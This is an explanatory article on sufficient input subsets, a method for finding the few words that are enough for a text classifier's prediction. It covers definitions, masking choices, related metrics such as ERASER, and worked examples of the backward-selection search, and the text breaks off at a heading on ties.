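# Sufficient input subsets: finding the few words that are enough for a text classifier's prediction

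## What it means for a few words to be sufficient

A sufficient input subset (SIS) is a small set of words in a text that is enough, on its own, for a text classifier to reach the same decision it reached on the whole text. A text classifier is a program that sorts or rates texts, for instance by marking an email as spam or estimating how many stars a reviewer gave. When the classifier is a neural network, it calculates its decision in many steps that people cannot usefully read. An SIS is one way to explain a single decision in terms of words instead of those calculations. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) defined the idea in *What made you do this?*, gave a procedure for finding these subsets, and tried it on networks for text, DNA sequences and handwritten digits.

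The text experiments used reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website where members review beers and rate aroma, appearance and palate separately. An LSTM, a type of network common in the 2010s that processes text one word at a time, was trained to predict the aroma rating from the review on a scale from 0 to 1. A prediction of 0.85 or more counted as positive. In one positive review, the words *smell*, *amazing* and *wonderful* were sufficient, because the predicted rating stays at 0.85 or above when a neutral stand-in replaces every other word. In other reviews, the sufficient words were *mango pineapple incredible* or *creme brulee brulee*. In a set of reviews not used for training, the median sufficient input subset (SIS) took up 3.9% of the text and the longest 17.3%.

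Some notation makes the idea exact. Write x for the text and number its words from 1 to p. The *decision score* f(x) is the number that the classifier gives for the decision under study: here the predicted rating, in many other cases the probability of the predicted class. The *threshold* τ is the score at or above which the decision counts as made, 0.85 in the beer example. Now choose a set S of word positions. The masked text x_S keeps the words at those positions and has a *mask*, the neutral stand-in, at every other position. The set S is *sufficient* when

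f(x_S) ≥ τ.

Since S holds positions, the same word can enter it twice, as *brulee* does. The text x_S is as long as the original review, with *smell*, *amazing* and *wonderful* in their original positions and masks everywhere else. A neutral mask can be chosen in different ways, and the choice can affect which subsets are sufficient. The definition also assumes that f(x) ≥ τ, so that there is a decision to explain, and that a text made only of masks scores below τ. If the all-mask text scored τ or higher, the empty set would be sufficient and the explanation would contain no words.

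Sufficient means enough for this classifier, and a person may find the same words poor evidence for the prediction. When Carter and colleagues trained a second network of a different design on the same reviews, the single word *delicious* was enough for a positive aroma prediction in 56 cases, although *delicious* mostly describes taste. Words that people consider good evidence may also be insufficient for the classifier. The LSTM gave one review a score of 0.928, but when only the sentences that annotators had marked as being about aroma were left unmasked, the score was about 0.62, well below the threshold.

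### Subset-minimal and smallest

The whole text is always sufficient, so a *rationale*, meaning a subset of the words offered as the basis of the prediction, must also be short for a reader to learn anything from it. A sufficient subset can be short in two senses. It is *subset-minimal* when no smaller part of it is sufficient, and *smallest*, or minimum-size, when no sufficient subset of the text has fewer words.

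Take a text of three words, *superb hoppy nose*, with τ = 0.85 and these invented scores:

| Words kept | f(x_S) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | insufficient |
| *hoppy* | 0.60 | insufficient |
| *nose* | 0.55 | insufficient |
| *superb* | 0.90 | sufficient, subset-minimal and smallest |
| *hoppy*, *nose* | 0.88 | sufficient and subset-minimal, but not smallest |
| *superb*, *hoppy* | 0.93 | sufficient only |
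| *superb*, *nose* | 0.92 | sufficient only |
| all three | 0.95 | sufficient only |

The pair *hoppy*, *nose* is subset-minimal because neither word reaches 0.85 alone, but it is twice the size of *superb*, which is sufficient by itself. The pair *superb*, *hoppy* scores higher than either of these subsets but is a worse rationale because *hoppy* is unnecessary. A smallest sufficient subset is always subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal one can be larger, as the table shows.

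The 2019 paper uses both meanings. Carter and colleagues describe their aim as a "minimal-cardinality" subset, meaning a smallest one, but their formal criterion only requires that no smaller part of the subset be sufficient. Being certain that a subset is the smallest might require scoring every subset, and a 100-word review has 2^100 of them, so they use an approximate search.

### The three criteria for a collection

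A single review can hold several sufficient subsets, and the procedure lists more than one where it can. An *SIS-collection* is a list of subsets S_1, …, S_K, no two of which share a word, that meets three criteria:

1. Each subset is sufficient: f(x_{S_k}) ≥ τ for every k.
2. No subset has a smaller sufficient part: if S′ is a proper subset of some S_k, then f(x_{S′}) < τ.
3. The words left over are insufficient: if R is the set of positions outside all the subsets, then f(x_R) < τ.

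In the toy text, *superb* by itself does not make a collection, because the leftover words *hoppy* and *nose* still score 0.88. Adding that pair completes the collection, because only masks then remain and they score 0.50. The ban on shared words keeps the search computationally manageable and stops the list from filling up with near-duplicates.

Most of the beer reviews yielded only one or two sufficient subsets for aroma. A long review of a barrel-aged barleywine yielded three. The reviewer called the aroma "phenomenal" and mentioned vanilla, bourbon, maple syrup and toffee.

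### Enough without being necessary

A set of words is *necessary* if masking it and keeping all the other words makes the score fall below τ. A sufficient subset need not be necessary. In the toy text, *superb* is sufficient, but the verdict is still positive without it, at 0.88. The barleywine review is a real example, with three sufficient subsets. The procedure looks for a second subset only if the text without the first still reaches the threshold, so the verdict on this review would still have been positive without the first subset.

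Two simple kinds of classifier are the extreme cases. If the score is the higher of two numbers, each computed from a separate group of words, and both numbers are above τ, then either group is sufficient and neither is necessary. If the score is instead the lower of the two, both groups are necessary and neither is sufficient alone. Carter and colleagues analyse generalised versions of both, which correspond to logical OR and AND. Their procedure returns one SIS per group in the OR case, and a single SIS that combines all the groups in the AND case.

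The same distinction arises when people mark evidence by hand. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, give the example of checking the claim that Joan Crawford had four marriages against an encyclopedia passage. One sentence states that she married four times. The next reports that her first three marriages ended in divorce and the last with her husband's death. Either sentence is enough to verify the claim, so it would be odd to penalize a model for finding only one. Glockner and colleagues therefore scored each model's selection against the single closest set of marked sentences and did not require it to recover every set.

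Some explanation methods look for the fewest words whose removal changes the decision, rather than the fewest that are enough to preserve it. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) first erased single words from sentences about films and measured the effect on the network's prediction for the correct label. They then proposed using reinforcement learning (a program that improves its choices by trial and reward) to find the smallest deletion that changes the decision. Their single-word results show that removing a word can raise a score as well as lower it. For example, erasing *skip* from the positive sentence "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" improved the network's prediction.

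On the toy text, testing deletions gives a different result from testing sufficiency. No single deletion brings the score below 0.85. The smallest deletion that changes the prediction removes *superb* and either *hoppy* or *nose*, one word from each sufficient subset. A reader learns from that pair which words to cut to change the prediction, but not that *superb* would have been enough by itself.

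Carter and colleagues have two complaints about deletion. The first is that the words it identifies depend on the rest of the text, whereas an SIS is sufficient on its own. This is true, but whether it is a fault depends on the question. An applicant who wants to know what would have reversed a loan refusal wants the rest of the application held fixed. The second is that the search can find adversarial artefacts, changes that flip a network's output but mean nothing to a person. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method resembles adversarial examples, but point out that it removes whole words, while the usual attacks make tiny changes to the numbers that represent the input. The second complaint is plausible, but the 2019 experiments do not test it, because the rival methods in them ranked words by importance and none searched for a deletion that would change the decision. The complaint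 also partly applies to SIS, since a review with 96% of its words masked is a strange input too.

### Sufficiency as a condition and as a measurement

A larger family of methods, *attribution*, scores each word by its contribution to the prediction. The highest-scoring words can then serve as a rationale.

Nothing in that recipe guarantees that the chosen words are enough, so somebody has to check. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built a benchmark for checks of this sort, with seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting evidence. Besides agreement with those marks, they proposed two scores that depend only on the classifier. For a rationale S, and with f for the probability of the predicted class, these are

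sufficiency = f(x) − f(x_S)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x_{[p]∖S})

where [p]∖S stands for all the positions outside S. The sufficiency score is the drop when one keeps only the rationale. The comprehensiveness score is the drop when one takes the rationale out and keeps the rest. DeYoung and colleagues remove words where Carter and colleagues mask them, but the comparison is the same in spirit.

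Despite its name, a lower sufficiency score is better. A score of zero means that the rationale alone supports the prediction as strongly as the full text does, and a negative score means that it supports the prediction more strongly. For comprehensiveness, a higher score is better. A value near zero suggests that the rationale had little influence on the prediction, and a negative value means that the prediction grew stronger when those words were removed.

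Low comprehensiveness can be misleading when a text contains more evidence than the prediction needs. The full toy text scores 0.95. For the rationale *superb*, sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.88 = 0.07. *Superb* is enough for the decision by itself, but its comprehensiveness is low because the other two words make up for its removal. If the rationale is the whole SIS-collection, comprehensiveness rises to 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45.

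On real data, the scores do separate informed rankings from arbitrary ones. For a dataset of film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues used a classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018. They ranked the words of each review with LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the text. They then averaged the two scores over rationales made of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Sufficiency was 0.093 and comprehensiveness 0.187, compared with 0.330 and 0.058 when the words were ranked randomly. Such averages are useful for comparing methods, but they do not show whether the highlighted words were enough for the decision on a particular review.

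Carter and colleagues require the words in an SIS to score at least τ on their own, so that f(x_S) ≥ τ. This limits the drop in score, f(x) − f(x_S), to at most f(x) − τ. For the beer ratings, where τ is 0.85 and scores cannot exceed 1, the drop is never more than 0.15. A rationale can still do well on the ERASER sufficiency score and fail this condition. If a text scores 0.86 and its rationale 0.84, the ERASER score is an excellent 0.02, but the rationale is not an SIS. If the text scores 0.99 and the rationale 0.85, the drop is seven times as large, yet the rationale qualifies. The SIS condition depends on whether the decision stands, regardless of how much of the score is lost. It also doesn't require any single subset to be comprehensive. Only the collection as a whole has to meet a comparable rule, which is that the leftover words must be insufficient.

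### Where the method came from

The requirement itself is older than SIS. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, had worked on the same beer reviews and wanted rationales that were "short and sufficient". They built the requirement into training. One network, the generator, selects words from the review. Another, the encoder, predicts the rating from the selected words and nothing else. The two train together to keep down a cost with three parts:

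(prediction error)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected words)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much brevity and continuity matter relative to accuracy. The term for switches favours unbroken phrases, such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" for a five-star rating of a beer's look. The training data doesn't need marked rationales. On appearance, the best version of the generator selected 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those were in sentences that annotators had labelled as about appearance. For words picked by an attention model, which learns a weight for each word as part of its ordinary training, the figure was 80.6%.

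This design has a clear advantage over methods that explain a model after training. The encoder receives only the rationale, so there is no doubt about which words the rating came from. With an SIS, the classifier processed the entire review, and the subset shows what it would have predicted from fewer words. But the networks of Lei and colleagues can explain only their own predictions, so someone who wants to explain a classifier already in use would have to replace it.

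Carter presented the alternative at a NeurIPS workshop in 2018, in *Local and global model interpretability via backward selection and clustering*. The conference paper followed in 2019, as did his MIT master's thesis, *Interpreting black-box models through sufficient input subsets*. The procedure treats the classifier as a fixed function from texts to numbers, runs masked copies of the text through it and compares the scores. It doesn't require retraining, a second network or gradients, which are the derivatives that show how small changes to the input would move the score. So it works on any model that returns a score, including one that a company offers only through an online interface.

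In the 2016 networks, sufficiency was one term in the training objective and could be traded against brevity. SIS makes sufficiency a fixed requirement and looks for short subsets that meet it. It also drops the earlier preference for phrases, so a subset can consist of words scattered across a review. One subset that the LSTM produced for a positive aroma reads, in full, *pineapple grapefruit pineapple grapefruit*.

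## Choosing the decision, the threshold and the stand-in for missing words

Before searching for a subset that satisfies f(x_S) ≥ τ, someone has to decide what f measures, how high τ should be, how to divide the text into units and what to put in place of a missing unit. Different choices can give different subsets for the same classifier and text, so a reported SIS means little unless the choices are reported with it.

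### Writing the decision as a score

The score must rise as the classifier moves towards the decision under study. The probability of the predicted class does this, and so does a predicted beer rating when the decision is "high rating". For a low rating the sign has to change. Carter and colleagues counted a predicted aroma of 0.45 or less as negative, which is the same as requiring

−f(x) ≥ −0.45.

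The rest of the procedure stays the same when the score is −f and the threshold is −0.45. In the test reviews, the single word *vomit* was sufficient for a low aroma rating 16 times.

When there are many classes, one can win with a low probability, such as 0.3 among ten classes. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) counts a subset as sufficient if the classifier still ranks the same class first, whatever its probability. In SIS notation, f is then the probability of the predicted class minus the highest probability of any other class, and τ is 0. The label stays the same, but a two-class model's confidence can drop from 0.99 to just over 0.5. This criterion suits a reader who wants to know why the text got its label, while a threshold on the probability is better for explaining why the classifier was so confident.

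A large language model used as a classifier needs one more step. Its output is a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The prompt can ask for a one-word answer, *positive* or *negative*, and the score then comes from the probabilities of those two tokens at the start of the answer:

f(x) = P(*positive*) / (P(*positive*) + P(*negative*)).

If the two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.20, the score is 0.75, and the remaining 0.20 belongs to answers that begin some other way. This remainder is worth tracking because a heavily masked text may lead the model to comment on the gaps instead of answering. If the two labels together have a probability of only 0.02, a score of 0.9 means that the scored label has a probability of just 0.018. The labels must begin with different tokens, and the instructions in the prompt should stay unmasked, since masking them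 would change the task.

Some commercial interfaces don't return these numbers (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026, *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*). If an interface returns only a label, f can be 1 when that label matches the original and 0 otherwise, with τ = 1. Checking whether a given subset is sufficient then takes a single call. Finding a short one is harder, because at each step the search masks the word whose loss leaves the score highest. When the score can only be 0 or 1, most candidates tie, so the masking order is largely arbitrary. The resulting subset is still sufficient but may be much longer than necessary.

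If the model's answers vary from call to call, repeated sampling can recover a finer score, which is the share of n answers that match the label. Its standard error is √(f(1 − f)/n), where f is the true share. When f is 0.8, twenty calls give an error of about 0.09. That is too coarse, because masking only the median word in an aroma SIS changed the LSTM's rating by just 0.011. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 1,600 calls for every masked text.

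### Setting the threshold

Carter and colleagues chose 0.85 and 0.45 from the distribution of the LSTM's predictions, far enough apart to isolate strongly positive and strongly negative reviews. Reviews with predictions in between got no explanation. For handwritten digits they used a probability of 0.7, and the top class reached that level for nearly every test image. For DNA they trained 422 networks, each predicting whether a particular protein binds to a sequence, and set τ for each network at the 90th percentile of its test predictions.

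The percentile rule makes sense when the scores have no natural cut-off, because a tenth of the inputs qualify whatever the scale. A classifier already in use usually has a cut-off. If a spam filter blocks email at 0.9, 0.9 is the right τ, because blocking is the decision that affects people. Raising τ makes fewer texts eligible and usually lengthens the subsets, as the worked example in the next section shows.

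The threshold τ must also be above f(x_∅), the score of the fully masked text, or the procedure returns no subset. When τ is below that score, Carter and colleagues call the decision a sort of default, one that the classifier would reach for a vast number of inputs, so it is hard to say what in the particular text is responsible.

In a two-class model, the two probabilities for x_∅ add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. With τ = 0.5, at least one class can therefore never have an SIS. Suppose the spam filter gives a fully masked email a 0.1 probability of being spam. Then no legitimate email has an SIS for "not spam" at any threshold up to 0.9. This is reasonable, because such an email passes because it contains nothing suspicious. With τ above 0.9, an SIS would instead show which words make the email look safer than a fully masked one.

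### Choosing the unit

Carter and colleagues converted the beer reviews to lower case, removed the punctuation and treated each word as a unit. BERT and later language models split rare words into subword tokens, so researchers must now choose between masking tokens and masking whole words. Masking a single token can leave a fragment that a reader can't interpret and that the model rarely saw in training, so researchers usually mask all the tokens of a word together. Sridhar and colleagues did this in their tests on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from 2024, replacing whole space-separated words.

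Larger units save a great deal of work. One full pass of the search tries every remaining unit at each step, so a text of p units needs

p + (p − 1) + … + 1 = p(p + 1)/2

scores. That is 20,100 for a 200-word review and 78 for the same review cut into twelve sentences. The price is precision. A subset-minimal set of sentences contains no unnecessary sentence, but it can contain many unnecessary words. For long documents, one compromise is to find sufficient sentences first and then search for words inside them, with everything else masked. The final subset still meets the threshold, though this route misses any short subset whose words lie in different sentences.

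Grouping words into phrases can capture meanings that no single word has, as in *not bad*, but someone has to choose the phrases, and the grouping can hide what the classifier does. When Carter and colleagues pooled the subsets from the LSTM and their second network, the word *not* alone was sufficient for a negative aroma prediction 247 times. The networks evidently treated *not* as negative whatever word it modified. Treating *not bad* as one unit would have hidden this. Single words are therefore the better default for checking a classifier for faults of this kind.

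### What to put in place of a missing word

A network receives each word as an embedding, a list of numbers (100 in the beer LSTM). Most masks replace that list with another.

| Mask | What the classifier receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Mean embedding | The average embedding over the whole vocabulary | Matches no real word |
| Random word | A word drawn according to its frequency in the corpus | Varies from run to run and may carry its own evidence |
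| Zero vector | An embedding made of zeros | May lie far from any real word |
| Padding token | The filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length | Normally occurs in a block, not in mid-sentence |
| Deletion | A shorter text | Pushes distant words together |
| Mask token | The symbol that models like BERT learned to fill in during pretraining | Many models have none |

Carter and colleagues tested the mean embedding and the random word in detail. They replaced a randomly chosen word in a randomly chosen training review and recorded the change in predicted aroma. After 10,000 replacements, the average change was about −0.0007 with either mask. The standard deviation was 0.013 for the mean embedding and 0.018 for the random word. Zero vectors, padding tokens and deletion all produced larger changes, but they give no figures for these. They concluded that those three carry more information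 than the mean embedding. They preferred the mean embedding to random words because it takes less computation and gives the same result every time.

Most words in a review hardly affect the rating. Outside the SIS, masking the median word moved the aroma rating by 0.000015. If a mask shifts the rating noticeably when it replaces words like these, it must be adding evidence of its own, which is a fair objection to the zero vector. A small shift is much weaker evidence that a mask is neutral. Replacing *amazing* with *wonderful* would also barely move the rating, even though *wonderful* is strongly positive.

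The narrower spread for the mean embedding isn't much evidence of neutrality either. Suppose, as a simplification, that the score is a sum of one contribution per word, each with variance s². Replacing a random word with a constant changes the score by an amount with variance s². Replacing it with another random word removes one contribution and adds an independent one, which doubles the variance and makes the standard deviation √2 ≈ 1.41 times as large. The observed ratio is 0.018/0.013 ≈ 1.38. An LSTM doesn't simply add up its words, but the match suggests that the extra spread comes from the randomness of the replacement. The test also replaced only one word at a time, whereas scoring a typical SIS means masking 96% of the text.

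*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) proposes a more direct criterion. If a stand-in x′ carries no information about the class y, then p(y | x′) = p(y), so the classifier's probability for the class matches how common the class is. Lu treats this condition as necessary but not sufficient. The condition rules out many natural-looking replacements. For example, a BERT classifier rated the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Replacing *confusing* with *brief* gave a probability of 0.03 for *negative*, and also replacing *plot* with *practice* raised it to 0.51, although *plot* and *practice* both look neutral.

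*What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) requires a fully masked text to give all classes roughly equal probability. If 10% of emails are spam, a blank email should get a spam probability of 0.1 under Lu's criterion and 0.5 under the equal-probability rule. Lu's criterion is easier to defend for a classifier that has learned the real frequencies. Checking either one takes a single call to compute f(x_∅), which also determines whether τ is high enough.

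### The objection that masked text is unlike the training data

The problem with all these masks is that a classifier trained on ordinary reviews has never seen a review made up almost entirely of masks, and nothing in its training determined how it should respond to one. Machine-learning researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but that masking words can bring in other influences. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words and then explains each prediction by masking the word. Every explanation compares the real score with f(mask), the score for the masked input, which the training data did not help determine. That score depends on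 the random starting weights and on settings such as the learning rate, so part of the explanation does too. The more common objection to masking is that nobody can tell whether the score fell because information disappeared or because the input was strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal find this objection too weak because, in their view, the cause is clear for any particular trained model: the prediction changed because the words changed.

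This does not affect the mathematics of SIS, since the subset is still sufficient for that classifier with that mask. But reaching the threshold may not show that the classifier learned to treat these words as evidence, because an accident of initialisation could have produced the same score.

The mask partly determines how strange the input is. Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random from two datasets, SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and SST-2 (whether a sentence from a film review is positive), and measured how far accuracy fell. They used BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with improved pretraining. The mask token did well, and so did an attention mask, which leaves a word in place but keeps the rest of the network from using it. On SST-2 with BERT, the zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. Filling the gaps with plausible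 words from a second model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it produces the most natural text. A likely reason is that plausible words add evidence of their own, as in Lu's example. The comparison did not include the mean embedding, so how well it works with transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and today's language models, remains unclear.

### Training the classifier on masked text

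As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose also training the classifier on masked text. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the original label. This raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points and removed most of the differences between masks. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

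They then looked for the best short rationales in both kinds of model, allowing each method about 1,000 runs of the network per text. Their parallel local search starts ten times from a random subset of fixed size. It swaps a kept word for a hidden one and keeps the swap if the result improves. The table gives ERASER sufficiency scores in percentage points, where lower is better, first for standard models and then for models trained on masked text. BoolQ and MultiRC consist of questions about a passage.

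| Dataset | LIME | Random search | Parallel local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 20.0 → 27.1 | −1.5 → 15.4 | −1.7 → 14.2 |
| BoolQ | 2.2 → −1.6 | −0.6 → −2.5 | −1.2 → −3.5 |
| MultiRC | −5.2 → −5.9 | −7.4 → −6.0 | −10.2 → −9.8 |

On SNLI, even random search found subsets that a standard model scored higher than the full text. After the model was trained on masked text, the subsets from the best search scored 14 points lower than the full text. So for standard models, part of the apparent sufficiency came from their untrained response to masks. The other two datasets showed no comparable effect, so the size of the problem appears to vary by task. Local search was the only method that consistently beat random search, and on SST-2 sentences short enough to try every subset, it matched the optimal sufficiency score. Hase and colleagues did not test the SIS procedure. Their searches also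 fix the subset's size and look for the best score, whereas SIS sets a minimum score and looks for a small subset that reaches it.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) extends the training to every level of masking. Half of each batch is left intact, and the other half is masked at rates drawn uniformly from 0% to 100%. Across 16 datasets this did not reduce RoBERTa's performance on ordinary text, though it could take about twice as many passes through the training data. On fully masked text, the best possible strategy is to guess the most common class. RoBERTa did worse than this with ordinary fine-tuning but matched it with masked fine-tuning, which roughly meets Lu's criterion. This version suits SIS better because the search passes through every masking rate until no words are left.

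Retraining a classifier on masked text has drawbacks besides the computing time. It produces a different classifier, whose subsets don't explain the original's decisions. The new classifier may also learn to react to the masks. In *The Confounder Trap* (2026), a study of causal estimates from text, an encoder trained on masked documents gave lower errors on full documents than on masked ones in three of four settings, apparently because it had become sensitive to the number of mask tokens.

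Bassan and colleagues object that random masking doesn't specify which words to hide or how many, and can hide the crucial ones while keeping the original label. Their network has a second output that marks a subset of the input. During training, the network processes the input again with everything outside that subset masked. Training penalizes the network for changing its prediction and for marking too much of the input. The method is similar to the one Lei and colleagues used in 2016, except that the prediction still comes from the whole text.

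### Masks for current language models

Most large language models are autoregressive, so they learned to predict the next token, not to fill gaps. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) inserts a mask token into prompts for such models and claims that this introduces no out-of-distribution artefacts. That is hard to accept without a test, because the mask token is an unfamiliar string to a model that never trained with it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues instead that autoregressive models have no learned state for missing information, and that zero vectors and padding don't supply one. Diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked positions, do have such a state.

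BERT falls in between because it was trained to fill in missing tokens, but with only 15% of the tokens in a text masked. *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (2026) reports that with far more tokens masked, BERT still distinguished between different arrangements of a text in all 1,000 texts tested. The paper calls these outputs usable but doesn't claim they are accurate.

For autoregressive models, recent work often hides words with the attention mask instead of deleting them. Deletion would change the position of every later token and require tokenizing the text again, as *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) notes. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) assumes at least one position outside the masked text, such as a start marker, because the attention formula divides by zero if every position is masked. Computing f(x_∅) with the attention mask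 requires the same precaution. This method also requires access to the model's internals, which commercial interfaces rarely give.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the output and leave the model as it is. They measure the bias due to masking as the divergence between the shares of texts assigned to each class with and without masking:

bias = Σ_c q_c ln(q_c / p_c)

where p_c is the share of class c on the original texts and q_c its share on the masked ones. If two classes split 50–50 on the originals and 80–20 under random masking, the bias is 0.19. Their correction takes the vector z of raw class scores for a masked text and replaces it with Wz + b, choosing W and b so that the corrected prediction agrees as far as possible with the prediction on the full text. With four classes that means fitting only 20 numbers. On medical images, questions and tables, this often reduced the bias more than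 retraining did.

They recommend a separate correction for each masking rate, which suits the SIS search reasonably well because all candidates at a given step have the same number of masked words and so get the same correction. However, the correction changes as the subset grows, which complicates the comparison with τ. Their corrections for text also stop at 90% masking, while a typical beer review has 96% of its words masked.

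No published study seems to have run the SIS search on a current language model with several masks, so we don't know how much the choice of mask changes the subsets. Anyone with a fixed classifier can check this on their own texts by rescoring each subset with a second mask, averaging over several draws if that mask is a random word. If *smell*, *amazing* and *wonderful* scored 0.87 with the mean embedding as the mask and 0.60 with random words, the higher score would depend heavily on the mask.

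## Running the search on one text

The search masks every word in a text, one at a time. It then restores words in reverse order until the score reaches τ again. The restored words are the first SIS. Carter and colleagues divide the search into three routines called BackSelect, FindSIS and SIScollection.

### The three routines

BackSelect orders the words by masking them one at a time. At each step, it tries masking each remaining word separately and gets the classifier's score for each resulting text. It then permanently masks the word whose absence left the highest score.

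```
BackSelect(S)                  S: the words still in play
    order = empty list
    while S is not empty:
        for each word i in S: compute f with i masked too
        take out of S the word that left the highest score
        add that word to the end of order
    return order
```

In the beer reviews, the first words the search removed were generally evidence against the decision. Removing most of the remaining words changed the rating little, and it fell steeply only when the search removed the last few.

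FindSIS goes through this order backwards, starting with a fully masked text.

```
FindSIS(order, τ)
    T = empty set
    while f(x_T) < τ:
        move the last word of order into T
    return T
```

FindSIS needs no new scores if BackSelect has kept its own, because BackSelect has already passed through every subset that FindSIS builds.

SIScollection calls the other two routines, sets aside the subset they find, and repeats the search on the remaining words as long as the classifier's score on those words alone is at least τ.

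```
SIScollection(text, τ)
    S = all words of the text
    found = empty list
    while f(x_S) ≥ τ:
        T = FindSIS(BackSelect(S), τ)
        add T to found
        take the words of T out of S
    return found
```

This loop would never end if the fully masked text scored τ or more, because FindSIS would keep returning the empty set. A program should check f(x_∅) first.

The last line of the pseudocode in the 2019 paper needs correcting. When the words left after removing the newest subset S_k score below τ, the pseudocode returns S_1, …, S_{k−1}, which leaves out S_k. This must be a mistake, because the paper also proves that the words outside the returned collection score below τ. For a text with only one SIS, the printed version would return nothing.

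### A worked example

Suppose the text is *lovely smell today not bad*, τ = 0.7, and the score is the larger of two parts. One part depends on *lovely* and *smell*, and the other depends on *not* and *bad*. The word *today* has no effect.

| Words unmasked | Part one | Words unmasked | Part two |
|---|---|---|---|
| *lovely*, *smell* | 0.90 | *not*, *bad* | 0.80 |
| *lovely* | 0.50 | *not* | 0.15 |
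| *smell* | 0.20 | *bad* | 0.05 |
| neither | 0.10 | neither | 0.10 |

The whole text scores 0.90, the larger of 0.90 and 0.80, so there is a decision to explain. Each row of the next table is one step of BackSelect, and each number is the score if the word at the top of its column is removed next. When words tie, BackSelect removes the leftmost one.

| Step | *lovely* | *smell* | *today* | *not* | *bad* | Word masked |
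|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | *today* |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | – | 0.90 | 0.90 | *not* |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | – | – | 0.90 | *bad* |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | – | – | – | *smell* |
| 5 | 0.10 | – | – | – | – | *lovely* |

In the first two steps, masking *lovely* would lower the score by only 0.10, because *not bad* keeps it at 0.80. Once *not* is masked, part two can no longer raise the score, and masking *lovely* would bring it down to 0.20. BackSelect recalculates the score for every candidate at every step to catch such changes.

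FindSIS now restores words, starting from the end of the order. *Lovely* alone scores 0.50, which is too low. Adding *smell* brings the score to 0.90, so the first SIS is {*lovely*, *smell*}.

The other three words, *today not bad*, score 0.80 together. This is above 0.7, so a second sweep begins.

| Step | *today* | *not* | *bad* | Word masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 | *today* |
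| 2 | – | 0.10 | 0.15 | *bad* |
| 3 | – | 0.10 | – | *not* |

When we add the words back in reverse order of removal, *not* scores 0.15 and *not bad* scores 0.80, so the second SIS is {*not*, *bad*}. The only word left is *today*, which scores 0.10. That is below the threshold, so the search stops.

The first sweep tested 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 candidates, and the second tested 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The program also scores the whole text and the words left over after each subset, which adds three more scores.

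### Running it again with another threshold

BackSelect does not use τ, so the first sweep is the same at every threshold. The scores after its five steps were 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10. The first SIS is therefore {*lovely*, *smell*} for any τ above 0.50 and up to 0.90, and {*lovely*} for any τ above 0.10 and up to 0.50. Later subsets need new sweeps because the first SIS determines which words are still available.

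| τ | Subsets found | Leftover words and their score | Candidates tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | {*lovely*, *smell*} | *today not bad*, 0.80 | 15 |
| 0.7 | {*lovely*, *smell*}, {*not*, *bad*} | *today*, 0.10 | 21 |
| 0.5 | {*lovely*}, {*not*, *bad*} | *smell today*, 0.20 | 25 |

At a threshold of 0.85, the phrase *not bad* drops out of the explanation, although the classifier's response to it has not changed. At 0.5, *lovely* is enough on its own, so *smell* is left for the second sweep. That sweep therefore starts with four words and tests ten candidates, so the lowest threshold gives the shortest first subset but the longest search.

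If the whole text scores below τ, the search returns nothing, even when some part of the text would reach τ by itself. A part can score higher than the whole because masking a word that counts against the decision raises the score. The documentation of seqgra, a genomics package that includes the SIS procedure, makes this convention explicit.

### Why the sweep goes all the way down

The search masks every word, even after the score falls below τ, because the score can recover. Suppose τ is 0.7 and the best scores with six, five, four, three and two words left are 0.90, 0.80, 0.65, 0.72 and 0.40. A search that stopped at the first failure would return five words. FindSIS builds up from the empty text, so it reaches the three-word subset first and returns that. Carter and colleagues saw this with an image of a handwritten 9. The network's confidence fell below the threshold during the sweep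 and then rose above it again, and the subset from the later stage was smaller and easier to interpret.

One could also start with a fully masked text and repeatedly add the word that raises the score most. This forward search can return more words than necessary because it first scores each word alone. Suppose the example text began with *nice*, and that *nice* scored 0.60 alone but added nothing to the other words. The forward search would take *nice* first, since *lovely* alone scores only 0.50. It would still need both *lovely* and *smell* to reach 0.7, so it would return three words. BackSelect starts with the full text, so it tests *nice* alongside the other words. They score 0.90 without it, so BackSelect would mask it first and again return {*lovely*, *smell*}. Working backwards can also fail, as the next section explains.

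### Ties

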